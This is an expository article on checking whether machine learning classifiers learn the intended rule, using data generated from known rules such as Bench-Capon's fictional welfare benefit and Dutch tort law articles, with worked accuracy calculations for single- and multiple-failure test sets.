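# Testing whether a machine learning model has learned the intended rule, using data generated from a known rule

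## Why a high test score does not show which rule was learned

Machine learning builds a computer program, called a model, from examples instead of hand-written instructions. For instance, training on a few thousand past decisions on benefit claims adjusts the model until it reproduces most of them. The people who train it usually also want it to learn the rule behind the decisions, so that it decides correctly on claims unlike any in the training examples. With real decisions they can seldom check whether it has, because nobody has a complete statement of the rule.

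Researchers can get around this problem by starting with a known rule. They write the rule down in full, use a computer to generate cases from it, train a model on those cases, and compare the model's answers with the rule. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, did this for a fictional welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated his experiment with modern software and applied the method to real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when someone must repair the damage from a wrongful act. Both studies found models that scored 98 or 99 percent while ignoring part of the rule.

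### Classifiers, labels and accuracy

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here always two, such as "entitled" and "not entitled". The input is a list of features, which are recorded properties like age or distance to the hospital. The label is the correct class for that input. A case is one combination of feature values together with its label.

The standard for whether a label is correct is usually called ground truth, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as reality, the thing that actually happened. If a model predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years, the ground truth is whether the student did. Generated data have no such event behind them, so a label is correct if it matches the intended rule, the written rule that the model is meant to learn and that determines the correct label for every possible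 case. A domain consists of the features, the values they may take and the intended rule.

Both legal studies train neural networks, although the tests work on any classifier. A neural network consists of nodes arranged in an input layer that holds the feature values, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Each node after the input layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training repeatedly runs cases through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts all the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. Bench-Capon's smallest network had 64 inputs, 12 hidden nodes and one output node, where 1 stood for entitlement and 0 for none. Everything it learned was stored in 780 weights and 13 biases (our own arithmetic), none of which is labelled with a name like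 "pensionable age".

Training adjusts a network to fit a set of cases called the training set. A network can fit these cases closely and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting, so researchers measure its accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, on a separate test set. They usually create the test set by randomly splitting one collection of data, whereas Bench-Capon ran his generating program again with a different random seed. Either way, the test cases come from the same source as the training cases and contain each kind of case in similar proportions. The test is therefore good at detecting a model that has only memorised its examples, but it cannot detect one that has learned a different rule that also gives the right answers on such cases.

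### Two rules that agree on the data

Suppose a swimming pool lets children use the deep end if they are at least ten years old and hold a swimming badge. These two yes-or-no features have four possible combinations. Suppose also that the club that awards the badge only takes children aged ten and over. The pool's records might then look like this:

| Ten or over | Badge | Intended rule | "Has a badge" | Cases in 1,000 |
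|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | admit | admit | 500 |
| yes | no | refuse | refuse | 200 |
| no | no | refuse | refuse | 300 |
| no | yes | refuse | admit | 0 |

"Has a badge" is a rival rule, meaning that it differs from the intended rule but gives the same labels on all the training data. A model that looks only at the badge scores 100 percent on the training set and on any test set drawn from the same records. A million more such records would not help distinguish the two rules, because none would contain a seven-year-old with a badge.

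If the club makes a few exceptions, so that 10 of the 300 younger children do hold a badge, the badge-only model scores 99 percent. A second model that uses both features but mislabels one case in fifty for an unrelated reason scores 98 percent, so it looks worse. The same badge-only model would score 75 percent on a test set containing each of the four combinations once, and zero on a test set of only young badge-holders. Its accuracy depends on how often the test set includes cases on which the two rules disagree. (We calculated all these percentages ourselves.)

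The number of rival rules that fit the training data grows very fast as features are added. The tort law domain has ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 possible cases. The smaller training sets that Steging and colleagues used contained about 35 percent of them, which leaves about 662 cases unlabeled. By our own arithmetic, there are 2^662 ways to label those cases, a number with 200 digits, and all of them fit the training data perfectly.

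A training procedure does not choose among these rules at random, and a preference for simplicity often helps it find the intended one. But a learner that selects the shortest rule that fits the data may learn a shortcut, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines as a rule that agrees with the intended one on all the training data and is shorter to state. In the pool example, the shortcut "has a badge" is shorter than the intended rule, "has a badge and is at least ten".

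Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, which showed that it had gone by position. No test that kept the original layout could have revealed this. The review also describes a classifier that found pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had become very good at recognising the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the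 hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

### Why Bench-Capon used an artificial problem

Bench-Capon studied open texture, the property of legal concepts whose boundaries the law leaves unsettled, so that someone has to judge whether a new case falls under them. Earlier programs for such questions all needed an expert to analyse the concept first. Neural networks seemed to remove that need, because in their purest form they require only decided cases, and nobody has to understand the domain. Critics objected that the networks gave answers without reasons, which may be acceptable in speech recognition, where a correct answer is justification enough, but is a serious defect in law. Defenders replied that one could find the reasons by examining the trained network.

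He turned these claims into three questions. Can a network classify the cases successfully? Can examining the network uncover an acceptable rationale for its answers? Can one derive rules from the network that describe the problem? Steging and colleagues define a rationale as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. A model's rationale is sound if it matches the intended rule.

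Judging a network's rationale requires knowing the correct rule, but the domains where people most want a network are the ones that nobody understands well. If a network trained on real claims relied on four conditions, an experimenter could not tell whether the correct rule has only those four or has six, two of which the network missed. Bench-Capon's first networks performed well using roughly four conditions out of six, and he points out that he could tell the four were incomplete only because he already knew the domain. Anyone without that knowledge would have seen an accuracy of about 99 percent and a plausible set of reasons.

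His other argument for an artificial problem is that a researcher can use a generating program to make training and test sets with whatever properties the experiment needs. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives an example with two numbers, a and b. The intended rule is that a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is that a alone is at least 5. A researcher must have both rules in writing to build the test set, because the shortcut has to give the correct answer in half of the cases and the wrong answer in the other half. A model that follows the shortcut therefore scores exactly 50 percent (our own arithmetic).

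Researchers who work with real data have to test for the intended rule indirectly. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of fake news partly by checking how well a classifier does when it gets only the metadata. If the classifier does well, there is reason to doubt the benchmark. This check can reveal a shortcut in the data, but unlike Bench-Capon's method, it cannot measure how far a given model is from the intended rule, because no written rule separates false news stories from true ones.

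One obvious objection, though I think not the most serious, is that six sharp conditions are not open-textured at all. Bench-Capon grants this. The problem appears open-textured only to someone who does not know the conditions, but the network also has to learn without being given them. He adds that similar experiments with blurred boundaries gave broadly identical results, but he gives no figures for them.

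Geirhos and colleagues observe that people mostly cannot formalise the intended solution to a complex problem, which is why they turn to machine learning. When the rule can be written down, nobody needs a trained model, because an ordinary program could apply the rule directly. An artificial problem with a known rule is useful for studying the training method. It can show whether a given kind of network, trained on a given kind of data, learns the rule that produced the data.

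### Right labels, same function, same steps

"The network has learned the rule" can mean three things. The weakest is that the model gives the right labels on a particular test set, which is all that accuracy measures. A stronger claim is that the model computes the same function as the intended rule, so it gives the rule's label for every possible case, including cases that were never tested. The strongest is that the model also reaches its answers by the same steps. In the pool example, it would check whether the child is old enough, check whether there is a badge, and admit the child only if both are true.

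The badge-only model labels the pool's original records correctly but computes the wrong function. A four-row lookup table computes the right function without following any of the rule's steps. So does a program that counts the yes answers and admits the child when the count reaches two.

In a small domain, a researcher can check which function a network computes by running every case. Steging and colleagues trained networks with one or two hidden layers on data that covered all 1,024 tort law cases, and the networks labelled every case correctly. This proves that the networks compute the right function, but it doesn't show what steps they use. The researchers note that, with all cases available, a simple lookup table would most likely be enough. Bench-Capon's evidence about the rationale is also mostly evidence about the function. He writes of examining the net, but he tested the age condition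 by feeding the net chosen cases and plotting its output against age, which doesn't require looking inside it.

Finding out which steps a model uses requires examining its internal activity. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have identical input-output behaviour at a given delay. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single internal node does so at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The researchers also trained 30 networks to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To find the nodes that carried the running answer, they overwrote the activity of a group of nodes with the activity that another input produces, and checked whether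 the output changed to match. The smallest group that passed this check more than 90 percent of the time had two nodes in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks' internal mechanisms plainly differ, though whether they use different steps depends on how finely one describes a step.

Even complete access to a network may not be enough to determine which steps it follows. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes each on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network's internal behaviour perfectly under the field's usual criterion. Many parts of the network also computed XOR on their own.

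### The order of the work

The researcher first writes down the rule and the permitted values of every feature, completely enough that no case is left to judgement. The researcher then generates cases, and the mix of cases determines which rival rules can go undetected. Ordinary accuracy is tested first, because Steging and colleagues see reason to examine a model's rationale only when the model already performs well. The researcher then uses test sets in which the label depends on one condition alone. Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, where programmers check one component of a program at a time. Errors on these sets point to the condition that the model missed. To correct the fault, the researcher changes the training data, retrains the model and repeats the tests. Trying to work out the model's steps from explanations or its internal structure comes last, when the researcher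 knows how the model behaves and has a written rule to compare the interpretation with.

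## Writing down the rule and its domain

A program that generates cases has to label every one of them without human judgement. The researcher therefore needs an exhaustive representation, which is a statement of the domain that gives a label to every possible case. For example, the researcher would write "less than 50 miles from the hospital" instead of "a reasonable distance from the hospital", which two officials could apply differently.

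An exhaustive representation can be short, because it does not have to list the cases. The pool rule, for instance, covers all four of its cases in one line. If there are few enough cases, the researcher can also create a complete dataset, which contains every possible case in the domain once, with its label. Both legal domains have an exhaustive representation, but only tort law is small enough for a complete dataset.

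### Six conditions of different kinds

Bench-Capon's fictional benefit covers the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023), in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, give its twelve relevant features and their permitted values:

| Feature | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Age | whole numbers from 0 to 100 |
| Gender | female or male |
| Con1, Con2, Con3, Con4, Con5 (contribution paid in each of the last five relevant years) | true or false |
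| Spouse (of the patient) | true or false |
| Absent (from the UK) | true or false |
| Resources (capital in pounds) | whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 |
| Type (of patient) | in or out |
| Distance (to the hospital, in miles) | whole numbers from 0 to 100 |

Another 52 features are noise, meaning they have no effect on the label. Each is a whole number from 0 to 100. Bench-Capon added them to see whether a network could pick out the twelve features that matter.

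A person is eligible if all six following conditions hold. In the formulas, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A Boolean feature is either true or false.

| | In words | In logic | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man) | (Gender = female ∧ Age ≥ 60) ∨ (Gender = male ∧ Age ≥ 65) | threshold that depends on another feature |
| C2 | Has paid four of the last five contributions | at least 4 of Con1 to Con5 are true | four out of five, in any order |
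| C3 | Is the patient's spouse | Spouse | positive Boolean |
| C4 | Is not absent from the UK | ¬Absent | negative Boolean |
| C5 | Has capital of no more than £3,000 | ¬(Resources ≥ 3000) | threshold |
| C6 | Lives within 50 miles if the patient is an in-patient, beyond that if an out-patient | (Type = in ∧ Distance < 50) ∨ (Type = out ∧ Distance ≥ 50) | numeric exclusive-or |

Bench-Capon meant these conditions to represent the types found in real benefits. He expected their difficulty for a network to increase in the order C3, C4, C5, C2, C1, C6.

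C3 and C4 each depend on a single true-or-false feature. C5 also depends on one feature, but the learner has to find the cut-off among 10,001 possible values. C2 involves five features, and only 6 of their 32 combinations satisfy it, though no single year is required. In C1, the cut-off for age depends on gender, so gender matters only from age 60 to 64. A model that ignores gender and uses 60 for everyone is wrong on 5 of the 202 combinations of age and gender. It gets 97.5 percent of them right without learning the dependence on gender that makes the condition hard.

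C6 is true when exactly one of two statements is true: the patient is an in-patient, or the hospital is at least 50 miles away. At any given distance, one type of patient qualifies and the other does not, so distance alone is no help in predicting whether C6 holds. The type of patient alone is almost as useless, since 50 of the 101 distances qualify for in-patients and 51 for out-patients. (The counts in this paragraph and the previous one are our own arithmetic.)

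Whether a condition is hard also depends on the learner. Steging and colleagues describe several projects that reused the benefit data. Bench-Capon's networks had failed to learn C1 and C6 properly, the two conditions he expected to be hardest. In 2000 he, Coenen and Leng tried association rules, which are statements that cases with certain values usually have another value too. They sorted the ages into three groups beforehand (under 60, 60 to 64, over 64) and removed the noise features, but still had difficulty with C6. Two other methods had more trouble with C2, the contributions condition. Johnston and Governatori's HeRo (2003), a program that learns rules with exceptions, reportedly produced very accurate rules that did not include contributions. Možina and colleagues (2005) had an expert explain misclassified cases to a rule-learning program, and C2 was again the most problematic.

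A plausible reason is that networks and rule learners represent conditions in different ways. A single network node can handle "at least four of five" by giving the five years equal weight and placing the cut-off between three and four. A program that learns simple if-then rules has to list five separate combinations of four years. C6 suits rule learners better, because two short rules can express it but no single node can. If all the hard conditions in a domain were of one kind, the results could reflect that kind of condition more than the learner.

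HeRo's rules also differ in form from Bench-Capon's. They award the benefit by default and list reasons to withhold it, while his list six requirements that a claimant must meet. The two forms can give the same labels, so choosing between them changes the steps used to reach a label but need not change the function from cases to labels.

Each feature of the benefit belongs to only one condition, so a researcher can make any one condition fail without affecting the others. Even without noise features, the domain has about 52 billion possible cases, and only one in 373 is eligible. With the noise features, the number of cases has 115 digits (our own arithmetic). Researchers therefore have to work with samples, and they include far more eligible cases than random sampling would produce.

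Steging and colleagues also defined a simplified version that keeps only C1, C6 and the four features they use. By our calculation, this leaves 40,804 possible cases. These are few enough to list in full, but the researchers sampled 50,000 cases instead.

### Two articles of the Dutch civil code

In *Rules, Cases and Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Zheng and Verheij describe a simple case under Dutch tort law in which a guest clumsily knocks over his host's antique vase and owes her its estimated value, 900 euros.

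Under article 6:162 of the Dutch civil code, people must repair the damage from an unlawful act if the act can be imputed to them, meaning the law holds them answerable for it. The article's second paragraph lists three kinds of unlawful act: violating a right, violating a statutory duty, and violating unwritten law on proper social conduct. It makes an exception for acts with a ground of justification, such as force majeure. The third paragraph allows imputation because of fault, law, or common opinion. Under article 6:163, there is no duty to repair if the violated norm does not serve to protect against the kind of damage suffered.

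Verheij (2017), in *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases*, broke these articles down into elementary statements. Steging and colleagues use ten of them as Boolean features:

| Feature | True when |
|---|---|
| dmg | someone has suffered damage by another person's act |
| cau | the act caused the damage |
| vrt | the act violates someone's right |
| vst | the act violates a statutory duty |
| vun | the act violates unwritten law on proper social conduct |
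| jus | there are grounds of justification |
| ift | the act is imputable because of fault |
| ila | the act is imputable because of law |
| ico | the act is imputable because of common opinion |
| prp | the violated statutory duty has the purpose of preventing such damage |

There is a duty to repair (dut) if five conditions hold:

| | Condition | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | Causation | cau |
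| c2 | Imputability | ico ∨ ila ∨ ift |
| c3 | Unlawfulness | vun ∨ (vst ∧ ¬jus) ∨ (vrt ∧ ¬jus) |
| c4 | Damage | dmg |
| c5 | Protective purpose | ¬(vst ∧ ¬prp) |

Verheij explains the less obvious features with examples. In one case, a roe deer jumped onto a road, and a driver who swerved to avoid it hit an oncoming car. The Supreme Court found no fault but still held the driver liable, and the civil code later adopted this ground as "common opinion". To illustrate protective purpose, Verheij imagines a dentist who loses business to an unlicensed competitor nearby. The dentist cannot use the missing licence to recover the loss, because the licensing rules protect patients, not other dentists.

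One of the domain's two exceptions is that grounds of justification cancel two of the three kinds of unlawfulness, but not the third, a violation of proper social conduct (vun). A literal reading of article 6:162 would apply them to all three. Verheij explains that Dutch legal doctrine often takes a violation of proper social conduct to imply already that nothing justified it. The formula makes 112 of the 1,024 possible cases positive, whereas the literal reading would make only 70 positive (our own arithmetic).

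The other exception, in c5, makes two of the conditions dependent, because the feature vst occurs in both c3 and c5. Violating a statutory duty can make an act unlawful, which supports a duty to repair, but it also raises the question of protective purpose, which can rule out the duty to repair. Across all 512 pairs of cases that differ only in vst, changing vst from false to true creates a duty to repair in 7 and removes one in 35 (our arithmetic). In the complete dataset, then, violating a statutory duty counts on balance against a duty to repair, which a casual reader of the article would hardly expect.

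An exhaustive representation also has to label cases that could not happen. By our count, cau is true and dmg is false in 256 of the 1,024 cases, which would mean that the act caused damage nobody suffered. The formula correctly labels all 256 "no duty", but they still count towards a model's accuracy on the complete dataset. Verheij's original model avoids this by using only 16 cases, which don't assign values to irrelevant statements. One specifies only that there is no damage. That works for studying legal arguments, but a standard neural network needs a value for every input.

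### Checking the representation by counting

If the researcher writes down the rule incorrectly, the mistake may affect every label generated from it, and a model that learns those labels perfectly will have learned the wrong rule. In a domain as small as tort law, the researcher can check for mistakes by counting the positive cases by hand and comparing the result with the program's output. We calculated the counts that follow ourselves.

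Both cau and dmg must be true, which leaves eight features. Seven of the eight combinations of the three imputability features satisfy c2, all except the one where all three are false.

The other five features are vun, vst, vrt, jus and prp. If vst is false, c5 holds automatically. The act is then unlawful if vun is true, whatever the values of vrt and jus (4 ways), or if vun is false, vrt is true and jus is false (1 way). Since prp can take either value, this makes 10 ways. If vst is true, prp must also be true for c5 to hold. The act is then unlawful unless vun is false and jus is true, which leaves 3 of the 4 combinations of those two features. Since vrt can take either value, this makes 6 ways.

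There are 16 ways to satisfy c3 and c5, so there are 7 × 16 = 112 positive cases. This matches the number Steging and colleagues report, 10.94 percent of 1,024.

The same method can check their condition test sets, in which all conditions but one are met:

- If only the imputability features vary freely, there are 8 × 16 = 128 cases, of which 112 (87.5 percent) are positive.
- If the unlawfulness features vary and c5 still has to hold, the five features have 32 combinations minus the 8 in which vst is true and prp is false. This leaves 7 × 24 = 168 cases, of which 112 (66.7 percent) are positive.

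Steging and colleagues publish exactly these sizes and percentages, with 168 cases in the "Unlawfulness" set and 128 in the "Imputability" set. But the text beside their formulas describes c2 as unlawfulness and c3 as imputability, which would put 128 cases in the unlawfulness set and 168 in the imputability set. The published sizes match the names only if those two labels are swapped, as they are in the table of conditions above. The wording of article 6:162 confirms the swap, since fault, law and common opinion appear in its paragraph on imputation. Verheij's 2017 model also assigns them to imputability.

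The mix-up also affects their explanation of the sizes. They say the "Imputability" set has only 128 cases because c3 and c5 depend on each other, but this dependence shrinks the "Unlawfulness" set, which would otherwise have 224 cases. The published sizes suggest the data are correct and only the description is wrong, so it is safer to go by the names of the test sets than by the condition numbers.

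Counting the positive cases does not reveal every mistake. Verheij's 2017 list of statements defines prp as the duty *not* having the purpose of preventing the damage, the opposite of its meaning in his formulas. Zheng and Verheij correctly give that definition to ¬prp. Someone who followed the 2017 definition when entering cases, but kept the formula, would mislabel 84 of the 1,024 cases. The total would still be 112 positives, because reversing the values of one feature only changes which cases are positive. Working through one example, such as the dentist and the unlicensed competitor, would expose the error.

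The benefit domain has a smaller discrepancy. The rule as worded allows a claimant capital of up to and including £3,000, but the formula for C5 excludes someone with exactly £3,000. This affects about one in 1.1 million possible cases (our own arithmetic), so a random sample of a few thousand will very likely miss it. A researcher can find such errors by checking each threshold at the stated value and one step to either side. "Four out of five" needs similar care, because the formula also accepts people who paid all five contributions, who make up a sixth of everyone who satisfies C2.

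The formula can also differ from what a court would decide. In the Spitfire case, which Zheng and Verheij describe, a military aircraft damaged a power line and a textile factory lost its electricity. The statutory duty that the State violated was not meant to protect the factory, but the court still ordered the State to compensate it because the State had also violated unwritten law. Condition c5 rules out a duty to compensate in all 28 cases of this pattern (our own comparison and arithmetic). The formula is still suitable for testing a model, since it is the intended rule, and the difference matters only to someone drawing conclusions about Dutch law.

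### Older datasets with complete rules

Machine learning researchers had built complete datasets from known rules well before the tort law experiments. Thrun and colleagues (1991) created the MONK's problems to compare learning algorithms. The cases are imaginary robots with six features: head shape and body shape (each round, square or octagonal), whether the robot is smiling, what it is holding (a sword, a balloon or a flag), jacket colour (red, yellow, green or blue), and whether it wears a tie. There are 432 possible robots, and each of the three problems uses a different rule:

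| Problem | A robot is positive if | Training cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | its head and body have the same shape, or its jacket is red | 124 |
| 2 | exactly two of its six features have their first listed value | 169 |
| 3 | its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal | 122, about 5 percent of them deliberately mislabelled |

The test set for every problem is the complete dataset of 432 robots, so a perfect score proves that a model computes the right function. A nearly perfect score is harder to interpret. In problem 3, a model that uses only the second half of the rule, and leaves out the half about green jackets and swords, is wrong on just 12 robots and scores 97.2 percent (our own arithmetic). A model that makes 12 unrelated mistakes would get the same score, so the researcher has to look at which robots the model got wrong.

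Problem 2 resembles the benefit's contributions condition, since both depend on how many features have a certain value. Problem 2 is more demanding, though, because it requires exactly two matches, so a third makes the case negative again.

The Car Evaluation and Nursery datasets, in the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, come from decision-support models that Bohanec, Rajkovič and colleagues built from hand-written rules in the 1980s. Each model is hierarchical, combining small groups of features into intermediate judgements and then combining those into a final one. In the car model, purchase price and maintenance cost determine the overall price. The number of doors, the number of seats and the size of the luggage boot determine comfort, which together with safety determines technical quality. Overall price and technical quality determine which of four classes a car belongs to, from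 unacceptable to very good.

Car Evaluation has six features and 1,728 cases. Nursery has eight features, 12,960 cases and five classes, and the model behind it ranked applications to nursery schools in Ljubljana. Each dataset covers every combination of feature values once. The published files leave out the intermediate judgements, so a researcher can test whether a program rediscovers them. The MONK's problems and the tort data also give a model only the features and the final label, but they were built with fewer levels between the two.

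Both datasets also show that a complete dataset can represent the parts of a rule very unevenly. Of the 1,728 cars, 1,210 are unacceptable, and 960 of those have only two seats or a low safety rating, either of which makes a car unacceptable. In Nursery, only two of the 12,960 applications belong to the class "recommend", so a model that never predicts that class can still classify 99.98 percent of applications correctly. We calculated the 960 and the 99.98 percent ourselves.

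### What each domain allows a researcher to test

The two legal domains differ in almost every way that affects testing. We calculated the number of cases for the benefit and the share of them that are positive ourselves.

| | Welfare benefit | Dutch tort law |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | fictional | fragment of a real statute |
| Relevant features | 12, Boolean and numeric | 10, all Boolean |
| Noise features | 52 | none |
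| Possible cases | about 52 billion without noise features | 1,024 |
| Positive cases | 0.27 percent | 10.94 percent |
| Conditions | 6, independent | 5, two of which share a feature |
| Data | sampled | complete dataset available |

Numeric features let a researcher find where a model places a threshold. Someone who varies a woman's age from 55 to 65 and keeps everything else fixed can see whether the answer changes at 60, at 63 or not at all. Tort law has no thresholds, so tort data cannot show whether a model has learned the right condition with a slightly wrong threshold. Možina and colleagues' rules, for example, were highly accurate but had a slightly wrong distance threshold. The tort data also contain no noise features, although a researcher could easily add some.

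In the tort law domain, a model can be checked on every case, which is impossible in the full benefit domain. But if a model is trained on all 1,024 cases, none are left to test whether it could have learned the rule from fewer. Steging and colleagues' smaller training sets avoid this problem. The simplified benefit would allow both kinds of test, since it has thresholds and few enough cases to list, but it omits the contributions condition and the noise features.

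Independent conditions are easier to test one at a time. In the benefit domain, a researcher can satisfy five conditions and give the features of the sixth every permitted value. This is impossible for unlawfulness in tort law, because when vst is true and prp is false, c5 rules out a duty whether or not the act was unlawful. The 56 cases missing from the "Unlawfulness" set (224 minus 168, our own arithmetic) have this combination of values. But only the tort domain can be used to test whether a model handles a single feature that both supports and defeats the same conclusion.

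Neither domain can be used to test the judgement that produces the feature values. In the tort data, whether an act violates proper social conduct is a single true-or-false feature, vun, but it can be the hardest question in a court case. Zheng and Verheij describe a café customer who fell through a cellar hatch that a delivery man had left open. To decide whether leaving it open was unlawful, the Dutch Supreme Court weighed the nature and scale of the feared damage, its probability, the benefits of the activity and the difficulty of taking precautions. A model trained on the tort data receives only the result, vun = true.

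## Generating the training and test cases

When a domain has too many possible cases to list, as the welfare benefit does, the way a program selects cases determines whether a test can detect a model that has missed part of the rule. Bench-Capon wrote his generating program in LISP, and Steging and colleagues published a modern version that anyone can rerun.

### How the program builds a case

The user of the published program chooses the number of cases, the share of them that are eligible (half by default) and the number of noise features (52 by default). For a set of 2,400 cases, the size Bench-Capon used for training, the program works as follows:

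1. It makes 1,200 eligible cases. For each condition, it draws values at random from those that satisfy the condition. One claimant might be a woman of 71 with £1,250 who lives 30 miles from an in-patient.
2. It makes 1,200 ineligible cases and aims 200 of them at each of the six conditions. In the 200 aimed at the capital condition, for example, it draws capital from £3,000 upwards, so that the condition fails.
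3. It fills in the other features of the ineligible cases at random across their full ranges, whatever that does to the other five conditions.
4. It gives every case random values for the noise features.

The program therefore sets the label first and then builds features to fit it. A programming error in step 1 or 2 would produce wrong labels, but the researcher can catch this by applying the written rule to every finished case and comparing the result with the label.

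That check would also reveal a problem in generators that label a point before adding noise to it. One generator in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) draws a random point in a square, labels it by whether exactly one of its two coordinates is positive, and then shifts the point slightly at random without updating the label. A point that crosses an axis ends up with the wrong label. A researcher may want the blurred boundary this creates, but the written rule no longer determines every label.

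When the cases are texts, it is safest to start from a structured description. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) trains a model to route legal communications within an organisation. Its generator first samples the facts of a communication, such as the deadline and the type of act, then computes the labels from those facts with fixed rules, and finally produces the text, so nobody has to read the text to decide its labels.

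### Multiple-failure and single-failure sets

Steps 1 to 4 produce a multiple-failure set ("type A" in the papers), whose negative cases may break several conditions at once. The published program also has a setting that changes step 3 so that the other five conditions are always satisfied. This produces a single-failure set ("type B"), whose negative cases each break exactly one condition.

The difference is larger than it sounds, because random values usually break most of the conditions. We calculated the following figures from the published ranges:

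| Condition | Chance that random values satisfy it | Share of negative cases that break it in a multiple-failure set |
|---|---|---|
| C1, pensionable age | 38.1% | 68% |
| C2, contributions | 18.8% (6 in 32) | 84% |
| C3, spouse | 50% | 58% |
| C4, not absent | 50% | 58% |
| C5, capital | 30.0% | 75% |
| C6, distance | 50% | 58% |

The program targets each condition with the same number of cases, but the contribution condition fails far more often than the spouse condition. An ineligible case fails 4.03 conditions on average, close to the 4.1 that Steging and colleagues give for the original data. Only about nine of the 1,200 ineligible cases, fewer than 1 percent, fail just one condition. One or two of those nine fail on age alone, and about one fails on distance alone. If a model ignores only one of these two conditions, the cases that fail on that condition alone are the only ones in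 the set it will get wrong. A single-failure set of the same size has 200 such cases for each condition.

In a single-failure set, each refusal also has exactly one reason. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to artificial pictures made up of 16 visual patterns. Six rules, two for each of three classes, determine the label, and every picture satisfies exactly one rule. The researchers checked by exhaustive enumeration that no two rules can hold at once, so they know which rule should appear in a correct explanation of each picture. But the rules need not cover every combination of patterns, so they are not an exhaustive representation.

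### What an incomplete rule scores

Suppose a model has learned the conditions on contributions, spouse, absence and capital, but treats the age and distance conditions as always satisfied. It gets every eligible case right. It also gets every ineligible case right that the program aimed at one of the four known conditions. It can only go wrong on the third of the ineligible cases aimed at age or distance, and even there it is wrong only if the random values happen to satisfy all four known conditions. The chance of that is

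6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.30 = 0.0141.

Half of all cases are ineligible, so the model gets 1/2 × 1/3 × 0.0141 = 0.23 percent of the set wrong, for an accuracy of 99.77 percent.

If a model has not learned u of the six conditions, its error rate is u/12 times the chance that random values satisfy all the conditions it has learned. In a single-failure set, the other conditions are always satisfied, so that chance is 1 and the error rate is u/12. A model that has learned k conditions therefore has an accuracy of (6 + k)/12 on that set.

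| Conditions the model knows | Multiple-failure set | Single-failure set |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 100% | 100% |
| all except age | 99.94% | 91.7% |
| contributions, spouse, absence, capital | 99.77% | 83.3% |
| contributions, spouse, capital | 99.30% | 75.0% |
| contributions, capital | 98.13% | 66.7% |
| contributions | 92.19% | 58.3% |
| none (always answers "eligible") | 50% | 50% |

(The calculation and the scores are our own arithmetic.)

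A model can thus score 98 percent on a multiple-failure set by applying only two of the six conditions. Which conditions it misses makes little difference, since a model that applies any four of the six scores between 99.2 and 99.8 percent. On a single-failure set, each missing condition lowers the score by 8.3 percentage points. Bench-Capon's networks scored 72 to 77 percent on such a set, about the same as a model that applies three conditions.

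Bench-Capon explained his networks' high scores with a rougher version of this calculation, assuming that each condition fails by chance half the time. A model that has learned one condition then identifies the 200 ineligible cases designed to fail it and half of the other 1,000, or 700 out of 1,200. A model that has learned four conditions identifies the 800 cases designed to fail those four. Each of the four also rules out half of the cases that remain from the other 400, leaving 200, then 100, 50 and finally 25. With 25 errors in 2,400 cases, he put the score at 98.95 percent.

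His assumption is right for three conditions, but the contributions, capital and age conditions each fail more than half the time. If he had been right about all six, ineligible cases would fail 3.5 conditions on average, not 4.1. We calculate that, under the published ranges, a model that ignores age and distance makes fewer than a quarter of the errors he estimated. This supports his conclusion that a network can perform very well without two of the conditions more strongly than his own estimate does. He did not publish his ranges in 1993, so the figure for his data could differ somewhat.

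The effect is stronger when a rule has more conditions, because a case that breaks a condition the model has missed is then more likely to also break one it has learned. In the simplified benefit, which has only the age and distance conditions, a model that ignores distance scores 90.5 percent on a multiple-failure set, and one that ignores age scores 87.5 percent (our own arithmetic), so ordinary accuracy would reveal either fault.

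Steging and colleagues provide a ready-made multiple-failure file of 2,000 cases. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) uses this file to compare methods by accuracy and leaves a thorough evaluation of the rationale out of scope. By our own arithmetic, a method that ignored age and distance would make about five mistakes on the file, so a high score is little evidence that a method has learned those two conditions.

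Single-failure sets have their own weakness, which is that they contain few cases close to a threshold. For example, a model that uses 60 as the pensionable age for everyone is wrong on only about 4 percent of the cases aimed at the age condition. That is 8 cases in a single-failure set of 2,400, so the model scores 99.7 percent. In multiple-failure sets of the same size, it would make about one mistake per 18 sets (our own arithmetic). To find a misplaced threshold, a researcher has to generate cases around it on purpose.

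### Balanced labels and natural frequencies

Half the cases in these sets are eligible because balancing the labels is common practice in machine learning. If the program drew every feature at random, only one case in 373 would be eligible, and a model that refused everyone would score 99.73 percent. This score is the constant-answer baseline, the accuracy a model gets by always giving the test set's more frequent label. Balancing the labels lowers the baseline to 50 percent and gives the model many more eligible cases to learn from.

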